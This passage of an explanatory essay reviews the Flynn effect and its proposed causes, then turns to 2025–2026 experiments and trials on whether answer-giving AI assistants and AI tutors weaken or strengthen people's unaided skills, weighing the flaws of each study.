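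The pattern of gains after 1950 supports him. Flynn and Dickens report that people in Britain and the United States improved little or not at all on tests close to school reading and arithmetic, but improved enormously at saying what two concepts have in common, completing matrix patterns, copying designs with blocks and arranging pictures into a story. Jobs that required more initiative, parents who took children's questions seriously, more demanding leisure and schooling might all have encouraged these skills. Schooling also distinguished the better reasoners in the Vai study.

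Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, used a similar idea to make predictions about individual questions. They proposed that later generations are better at matching things that play the same role in a pattern even when they look nothing alike, so the gap between generations should be widest on questions that require this. They had already found such differences on matrix problems, and in 2014 they extended the theory to series of letters and words, comparing people of the same age from different generations. Testing these predictions is more informative than showing that scores rose on abstract tests, because a general improvement in ability would not produce the same pattern across questions.

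Flynn's account can't be complete, though. Studies have also found gains in infants, who are too young to have learned to sort animals into categories such as mammals. In rural Kenya, where television and office jobs were rare, children's scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, more than four times the worldwide rate for fluid tests. *IQ on the Rise* (2003) reports that these gains were largest on matrices, and lists nutrition, schools, parents and a more complex environment among the possible causes.

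### How a small push could produce a large gain

None of these causes alone looks big enough to raise scores by 20 points in a generation, and research on twins seemed to rule out such a rise. Identical twins raised in different homes end up with very similar IQs, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen concluded that genes account for about 75 per cent of the differences in IQ between people. Flynn applied Jensen's reasoning to the gains and found that, for environment to explain them, the average home of the new generation would have to be better than 99.9 per cent of homes in the previous one. Genes could not have changed fast enough to explain the gains instead.

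Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in 2001, which they explain with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than others enjoys the game more, plays more and improves. The school team picks the child, who then gets professional coaching. Identical twins raised in different homes start with the same slight advantage and end up practicing similar amounts. Researchers who compare the twins therefore attribute all the gains from practice to genes, which hides the strong effect of an environment that the genes helped select.

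Other people multiply the effect. When television made basketball popular, more people played and the standard rose. Once some players could shoot with either hand, others had to learn to as well, which raised the standard again. Dickens and Flynn call this the social multiplier. They think rising standards of conversation and work could have raised mental performance in the same way.

A simplified version of the model shows how much difference this makes. Let *u* be an outside push, such as the benefit of an extra year at school. Let *m* be individual feedback, the part of a person's own gain that returns as further gain through better surroundings. Let *s* be social feedback, the further gain for each person when the average rises by one point. If *x* is a person's total gain and *X* is the average gain, then

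*x* = *u* + *mx* + *sX*.

When everyone receives the push, *x* equals *X* on average, and so

*X* = *u*/(1 − *m* − *s*).

With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3, a push of 1 point to everyone raises the average by 1/0.2, or 5 points. The first point produces another 0.8, which produces another 0.64, and so on, with the total approaching 5. If only one person in a large society receives the push, the average hardly moves and that person gains 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 points. The same push therefore produces two and a half times as large a gain per person when everyone receives it.

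In this model, gains last only as long as some influence sustains them. Genes and lasting changes in society affect people throughout life, but a two-year enrichment programme ends, which would explain why children often lose their gains after leaving one.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. If *m* and *s* add up to 0.7, the 1-point push produces a gain of 3.3 points, and if they add up to 0.9, it produces 10. Dickens and Flynn showed that plausible values could produce a rise of 20 points in a generation, which answers the claim that an environmental explanation is impossible but does not show that the rise happened this way. Pietschnig and Voracek knew of no direct test of the theory. On this point they cited *Intelligence* (2012), a review by Nisbett, Aronson and colleagues, including Dickens and Flynn themselves.

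John Loehlin also doubted that the feedback could work fast enough. David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers argued that if able people increasingly found better environments, scores should have spread out, but in several countries the spread has narrowed. Dickens and Flynn replied that the link between ability and environment had not grown much stronger over time, so the model did not require a wider spread.

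Michael Mingroni proposed hybrid vigour as an alternative explanation, the idea that children benefited genetically as people increasingly married outside their own communities. He pointed out that height, head size, short-sightedness and autism had also increased, which suggested a single biological cause. Dickens called this the best argument his critics had made, but answered that the trends no longer coincided and that the rise in autism may reflect more diagnosis. Later calculations suggest that hybrid vigour could add at most 3 points in 50 years.

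Some critics also called the model circular, because average IQ affects individual IQ and individual IQ affects the average. Dickens replied that scientists routinely study systems in which two things influence each other. He is right that this isn't a logical flaw, but it makes the model hard to check. When individual and average IQ rise together, a researcher can't easily tell how much each contributed to the other.

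### Whether the scores still measure the same thing

Suppose a vocabulary test from 1950 includes a word that has since dropped out of use. Young people today may know as many words as their grandparents did and still get that one wrong. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance between two generations if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever generation they belong to. The outdated word breaks this condition. So would a type of puzzle that was once unfamiliar to everyone and later appeared in children's magazines.

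People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *g*, or general ability. If a rise in *g* explained the Flynn effect, a test that depends on *g* twice as strongly as another should show twice the gain. In 2004, Wicherts and colleagues checked for such patterns in five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. None of the five satisfied measurement invariance, and gains on some subtests were too large or too small for a rise in the underlying abilities to explain. They concluded that the gains are not simply gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure, including *g*.

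People may still have made real gains, becoming much better at certain kinds of problem without becoming better at thinking in general, just as Thorndike and Woodworth's participants improved mainly on shapes like the ones they had practised with. The Austrian results from 2005 to 2018 fit this explanation, because scores rose on every ability while the correlations between abilities weakened. Schooling may work similarly. In 2015, Ritchie and two colleagues reported on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. Education was linked to better scores on particular skills, with no sign that it had worked through *g*.

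Pietschnig and Voracek also conclude that the gains were not in *g*, since scores rose less on the tests they assumed depend on it most. They ranked tests of knowledge highest and fluid tests lowest, but Flynn and Dickens say the tests with the greatest gains are often called the best measures of intelligence, which would reverse the ranking. The result from Wicherts and colleagues is more convincing because they estimated from the scores how strongly each test depended on the underlying abilities.

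Falling scores raise the same question. According to the 2026 Nordic review, a recent study of Norwegian conscripts attributes the changes in their scores to changes in how the test works and to specialised skills. Scores on vocabulary and arithmetic had fallen sharply since the mid-1990s. Some of the words tested had become dated, so lower vocabulary scores do not necessarily mean young Norwegians know fewer words.

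### Where tools might come in

Pietschnig and Voracek find little support for some psychologists' suggestion that television, computers and video games help people with matrix problems by training them to analyse images. Scores rose fastest in the 1920s and early 1930s, before any of these devices was common, and they rose very fast in rural Kenya. In one study, expert video-game players did no better at matrices than other people. These objections apply only to screens, so books, newspapers or printed diagrams could still have had an effect.

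Tools could also have contributed to the declines. Oberleiter and colleagues speculate that young Germans with smartphones spend less time reading maps, solving puzzles and drawing, but they had no data on phone use. Smartphones and search engines can't have started the decline in Norway, because men born in 1975 took the army's test in about 1994, before Google existed and long before most people had smartphones.

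The pocket calculator is a better candidate in Norway, because arithmetic was one of the skills that declined. A study cited in the Nordic review attributes the fall partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a post on a test company's forum, describes a related explanation, that Norwegian schools shifted from teaching calculation by hand to teaching mathematical concepts. This would be substitution across a whole country, which the classroom calculator trials did not test. But no one compared conscripts who had relied on calculators with similar conscripts who had not, and the schools could have changed what they taught for other reasons.

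The long rise in scores loosely limits how much harm tools can have done. For most of the twentieth century, people used more and more tools and still did better on unaided tests, so any damage to the skills tested was smaller than the gains from everything else. We can learn little from this about any one tool. A 30-point rise could combine a gain of 25 points from schooling and health with a gain of 5 from tools, or a gain of 35 from schooling and health with a loss of 5 from tools. Skills the tests don't measure, such as finding one's way through a city, could also have declined without affecting the scores.

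In the Dickens and Flynn model, with the numbers used above, a tool whose direct effect is a loss of 1 point would lower a lone user's score by 2 points, but would lower the average by 5 if everyone adopted it and came to expect less of one another. An experiment that gives a tool to a few hundred people would miss most of that loss, or most of the gain from a helpful tool. No study of the Flynn effect has isolated what any tool contributed. A study modeled on the Norwegian school reform could do so if a tool reached some districts several years before others for reasons unrelated to ability, and everyone later took the same test without it.

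## AI that supplies answers: what people can do after it is taken away

Researchers can randomly assign people to use AI, which they could not have done with schooling or television across a whole generation. They can give an AI system to half the people in an experiment, take it away, and test everyone without it. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with AI that gave complete answers on request. In most of their trials, the people who had used the AI did worse afterwards than those who had worked without it, but in one they did better.

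### How getting the answer first could do harm

To work out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 by hand, someone has to rewrite 1/2 as 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, multiply to get 15/48, and reduce that to 5/16. With a chatbot, they can type "answer?" and copy the result. If the problem is given in words, a calculator user still has to choose the operation, but a chatbot can do that too.

The obvious drawback is lost practice. A person who copies 5/16 doesn't have to recall the rule for subtracting fractions, and doesn't make the mistake that would show they had misunderstood it. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such challenges "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down while they study but help them remember later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If effort is part of how a skill forms, an assistant that removes the effort by default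 also removes chances to learn.

People may also become less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible reasons. Someone who has been getting answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take that long, so working alone feels harder than before. And people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have solved it.

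Missing practice matters most for skills people are still learning, and the resulting gap in scores should still be there a week later. Unwillingness could lower anyone's score, even on a skill they learned decades ago, but the effect might be gone the next morning.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions. The table shows the results of the unaided tests.

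| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Effect size (*d*) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment found the largest gap but has a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The comparison group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while most of the weakest in the AI group remained. If everyone excluded had failed all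 three test problems, putting them back would eliminate the gap, giving both groups a solve rate of roughly 55 per cent.

Liu and colleagues recognised this and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who got none right. This time they excluded 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar showing the solutions to the three easy problems, which it lost when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people who took the three-problem test. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so this experiment, the better of the two on fractions, is only weak evidence that AI makes people give up.

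In the reading experiment, people answered one practice question for the SAT, an American university entrance test, then five more with or without GPT-5, and finally three alone. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Lost practice can't easily explain this, because adults don't become noticeably worse readers by missing five practice questions. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation, especially since a right answer earned nothing. People may have resented losing the AI, or may have continued not to read the passages.

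All three tests took place right after the AI was taken away, so the effect could have worn off within hours. Liu and colleagues warn that months of daily use might do cumulative harm, but acknowledge that their experiments can't show this.

The researchers also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who had mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems. The 27 per cent who had wanted hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. Because people chose which kind of help to ask for, these results don't establish that answers are harmful and hints are harmless.

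The remaining 12 per cent reported not using the AI at all, and they solved 89 per cent of the test problems, against 77 per cent in the comparison group. Since both groups had practised without AI help, the non-users were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. The people who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but such a short, easy test can't separate people who are good at fractions from people who just get by.

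### Charging for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how much help people used by randomly varying its price. They analysed results from 124 American graduates, who solved puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and end. For the 20 minutes in between, one group had no help, and the other two could pay a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object at a time. Each request cost one group about 1.5 cents of their bonus and the other about 2.7 cents.

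People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, and people with expensive help asked 3.3 times. All three groups improved at the puzzles between the first and last phases. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help.

This order is what we would expect if help interferes with learning, but the evidence is thin. The difference between cheap help and no help reached only *p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The difference in the number of requests met only the same loose standard, so it is also uncertain whether the price changed how often people asked for help. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per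 puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Two people might each ask once per puzzle, one after five seconds and the other after a minute and a half. The share of time people spent working alone predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not once the researchers had allowed for initial ability.

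This result fits the idea that getting help is harmful when it comes before an attempt. It also agrees with the earlier finding that people who tried a programming problem before searching Google did better afterwards. But the estimate for time spent alone was only just distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask for help, so persistent people may have tried for longer and also learned more, whatever help was available. Wu and colleagues therefore call the result an association.

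### School mathematics and a new programming library

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had some high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey practise with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Liu and colleagues report that the hint version avoided part of this harm. The pupils had not chosen between hints and answers, so this is much better evidence that the difference matters than the comparison among Liu's own participants.

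A trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that professionals face the same problem when they learn something new. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a task using an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an effect size of 0.74 in favour of working without AI, and says the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

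With only about 26 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. The engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. If that result holds up, it is worrying, because programmers need this skill to check AI-written code. The lowest scorers had delegated the work to the AI, but again, nobody had assigned them to use it that way.

### Two trials of learning about a new subject

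Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing students. Barcaui gave 120 business undergraduates in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others were to use textbooks, articles, course notes and ordinary search engines. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent right, and the others 68.5 per cent, an effect size of −0.68 for ChatGPT.

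The ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8, which explains part of the gap. Adjusting for study time reduced it from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. But for a student who would use ChatGPT to finish early, the full 1.1 points is the better estimate of the loss.

The trial has several weaknesses. Nearly 30 per cent of the students never took the test, and nobody monitored whether the comparison group avoided AI. Barcaui assigned each student one topic but tested them on all the topics, which makes it less clear what the scores measure. Because the students were not tested straight after the presentations, the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place, rather than forgetting faster as Barcaui concludes.

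Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI system they liked, and about two-thirds of them used the ChatGPT account provided. All the students then took a five-question test without AI. The group with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). On a new ten-question test a week later, also without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead (again 0.27 standard deviations).

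They also wrote a second essay that week without AI. Graders rated the AI group's essays higher for style and relevance, but the difference in overall quality was not statistically significant.

The effects are modest, about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. Cheating may have inflated the first gain. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a third of the gain. Cheating on the first test would not directly explain why these students were still ahead a week later.

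The results may differ partly because the AI replaced different steps. In the fraction experiments, it did exactly what the test later required. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts. Students with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they most often used ChatGPT to explain ideas. For many of them, it seems to have replaced some drafting and left more time for the subject.

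The other difference is time. The Middlebury students had to stay in the room for most of an hour, so they gained little by finishing early, and both groups worked for about the same time. Barcaui's students were free to stop, and the ones with ChatGPT studied for little more than half as long. AI could help students learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less at the end of a course. Contractor and Reyes make the same point, and say their results don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They also describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which AI raised homework marks but lowered exam results. Exam results fell most among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it.

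Contractor and Reyes also used the students' ChatGPT logs to separate those who had the AI do the work from those who worked with it. A week later, the estimated gain on the test was 0.19 standard deviations for students who had the AI do the work and 0.29 for those who worked with it. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the students had chosen for themselves how to use the AI. The two groups differed more on essays. Students who had the AI do the work handed in better essays while they had it, but a week later their essays were no better than anyone else's.

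### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) recorded students' brain activity as they wrote essays. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who wrote with AI showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and cognitive control. These students also remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. The title of Kosmyna's paper refers to an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

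Liu and colleagues count this among the studies limited by small samples, but a larger sample would not solve the main problem. When an AI system writes part of an essay, the student has less to do, so less brain activity is expected. The lower activity shows that the student is offloading work at that moment, as a person does with a calculator, but it doesn't show that the brain has lost any ability. The poorer memory for the essay is more interesting, but people generally remember their own sentences better than someone else's.

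Surveys cover more people and longer periods of use, but they can't separate cause from effect. Michael Gerlich (2025) linked frequent use of AI tools to more cognitive offloading and weaker critical thinking. In a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported reflecting less on their work, caring less about understanding it and thinking less critically. Experience with AI did not weaken this association.

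Choudhuri and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which trust in AI leads to routine use, and routine use reduces engagement. But the data would look much the same if students who never enjoyed hard thinking were the first to let AI do it for them. The students also rated their own habits and took no test of reasoning, so those who reported thinking less critically about their coursework may have been less capable than other students or just more honest about their habits.

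### Skills that never form and skills that fade

The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had no knowledge of the programming library to lose, but they missed the chance to acquire it. The same is true of Barcaui's students, who had no formal training in the subject. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* stresses that whether someone is a learner depends on the task, so an expert programmer is a beginner with a new library. Liu's participants are a mixed case, since most adults once learned fractions and have half forgotten them.

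To find out whether AI makes people lose a skill, researchers have to study people who already have it. A 2018 study described by Lenharo shows that such losses are possible with an older kind of automation. Accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when it was taken away. The system did not use AI, and they had used it for far longer than any experiment on AI has lasted.

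The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

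In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, very experienced doctors became noticeably worse within a few months at a task they were still doing unaided on many days.

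But no comparison group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

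The doctors may also have been busier, and doctors in a hurry may miss more. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically the same in both periods.

The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance may explain this, rather than AI doing more harm to better doctors, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if its doctors' skill has not changed.

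In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that such doctors are reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably spots adenomas, they say, doctors practise spotting less and may focus more on examining the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This shift would be harmless as long as the tool kept working, or the hospital made sure its doctors could manage without it. The study can't test the idea, because it didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

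A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 39.5 per cent with it, then fell to 36.3 per cent after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients where necessary, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI.

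They suggest that the Polish loss could be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Other explanations are possible. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it. Any loss in Poland may also have involved smaller growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. And the Norwegian trial can't rule out a substantial loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

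The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of two years after joining the trial, and the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in what the doctors detected without it. That is the longest follow-up in any of these AI studies. In the randomised trials, the longest gap between using AI and taking the unaided test is 45 days, in Barcaui's trial, after a single assignment.

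A loss like the Polish one might not harm patients overall if doctors used AI often enough. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma) by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised the Polish doctors' original rate from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent, and their unaided rate really fell to 22.4, they would need to use AI in 43 per cent of examinations to find adenomas as often as before. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the unaided doctors in those trials might already have lost some of their skill, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. If the 8.1 points should be added to 22.4 instead, the doctors' rate with AI would be only 30.5 per cent, and they would need to use it in 74 per cent of examinations to match their original rate.

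## AI that teaches, questions or argues: gains that remain

In most of the trials where AI users later did worse, the AI had done the step that the final test required. AI can also help while leaving that step to the person. Suppose a pupil works out 7/8 − 1/2 by subtracting the tops and bottoms separately, and gets 6/6, or 1. A chatbot could give the answer, 3/8, or it could ask how many eighths make a half. After the question, the pupil still has to convert the fraction and do the subtraction.

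Feedback on the error can leave the pupil more to do. If the AI only points out that taking something away from 7/8 can't leave 1, the pupil has to find the faulty step. The AI could also highlight the 8 and the 2, which shows the pupil where to look but not why it matters. Or it could offer a new example, such as three quarters of a pizza minus half a pizza. The pupil's method gives a whole pizza, so the pupil has to compare the method with the picture and work out a better rule.

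Counterarguments do something similar for beliefs. Someone who thinks the World Trade Center can't have collapsed from fire, because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, may read that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. They still have to judge whether this is true and whether it answers their reason for doubt.

All this help works only if people make an effort themselves. A pupil can ignore a hint, or keep guessing until the hints give the answer away. Hints prevented most of the harm in the Turkish school trial, but the 2026 tutoring trials show that results depend heavily on whether students use the help at all.

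### Tutors in schools and universities

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports the most encouraging school trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. In a random half of the classes, teachers devoted two of the four weekly lessons to Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. After eight weeks, these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

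Pupils asked for direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2 per cent of its messages. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which pupils apparently took without Gemini, so the gain looks like an effect *of* the tool. Pupils took the last test at the end of the trial, so it can't show how long the gain lasts. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but taught as usual, so the trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets and the work in pairs.

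Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimates that pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers limited some pupils' gains.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial aimed at weaker pupils. For two years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools spent their remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. The Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year on the district's standardised test.

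Khanmigo may have had little to do with it. Almost all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. One message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies like "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils used it no more than before.

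Oreopoulos and Low also compared the gains with earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. They found a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice, while the earlier research had found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. This comparison is much weaker than a randomised one, and their own estimate is consistent with anything from no gain to 0.015 per hour, so Khanmigo could have contributed something. In a companion experiment in the same district, they randomised access to an AI tutor during a single class. Pupils with the tutor did better on their next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and too imprecise to rule out chance.

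### The university where grades fell

Liu, Sweet and colleagues found more alarming results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In autumn 2025 they randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their course websites. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Students with access also participated far less in online course activities.

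In practice, the assistant did little tutoring. It gave direct answers unless the instructor changed a setting, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). About three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for feedback on the student's own work.

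It is also hard to see how the assistant could have done so much damage, because only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used it. If it harmed only them, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations each (0.29 divided by 0.15) to lower the overall average by 0.29. A loss that large would put an average student below 97 per cent of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks this is reason enough to doubt the result. Offering an official assistant might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT more freely, or made instructors less active online. Or the instructors who got the assistant could easily have been stricter markers, since there were only 15 in each group. Final grades also usually include coursework done at home, so they aren't a test of unaided work.

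A larger trial used a much better test and got the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors of statistics, data analysis and related subjects to design AI help for their own courses. Some built coaches that asked questions or set practice problems, and others built characters for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, then compared how exam results had changed since earlier years. In supervised exams without AI, students in classes that started at once did 0.32 standard deviations better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

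Li and colleagues left out ten classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use. That makes sense for a study of unaided skill, but they hadn't planned it. An instructor who spends weeks building new exercises may also teach better for reasons unrelated to AI. And the trial was too small to show which designs worked, so it doesn't establish that the required attempt caused the gains.

| Trial | Who arranged the use of AI | How much students used it | Final measure | Effect in standard deviations |
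|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in set lessons | About 15 hours in eight weeks | Test by an outside company, apparently without AI | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Teachers set the practice, pupils chose whether to ask the tutor | Seldom | District's standardised test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | Mostly students themselves | About 15 per cent tried it | Final course grades | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
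| 19 universities | Instructors, with their own designs | Varied widely | Supervised exams without AI | +0.32 |

The two large gains came where teachers had planned what students would do with the AI. But this pattern comes from only four trials, which also differed in country, age and subject. Supervision can also increase use without raising scores. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (*Access is Not Enough*, 2026) gave some elementary pupils an in-person tutor to help them with an AI reading programme. According to Oreopoulos and Low, those pupils used the programme more but did not become better readers.

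The quality of the AI's teaching seems to be less of a problem. For *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran an experiment in five British schools in which an AI model drafted messages and human tutors checked them before sending. Pupils who got these messages then solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. *StudentBench* (2026) compared human tutors with AI tutors working alone. Students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, made equivalent gains with both on questions the tutors had not seen. In both studies the students were already in a conversation with a tutor, which most of the Tennessee pupils avoided.

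### Directing attention and structuring questions

A chess program can recommend a specific move, or it can signal only that a position deserves careful thought, leaving the player to find the move. Poulidis and colleagues studied both kinds of advice. Wu and colleagues report that the effects depended on which kind players received, and cite this to support a distinction between AI that replaces human reasoning and AI that complements it.

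The distinction is useful, but people can come to depend on having their attention directed. In an ordinary game, players have to notice for themselves when a move is critical. This is a large part of playing well, and players who always get a signal may not practise it. To find out whether the advice improves players, researchers would have to test them after the signals stop.

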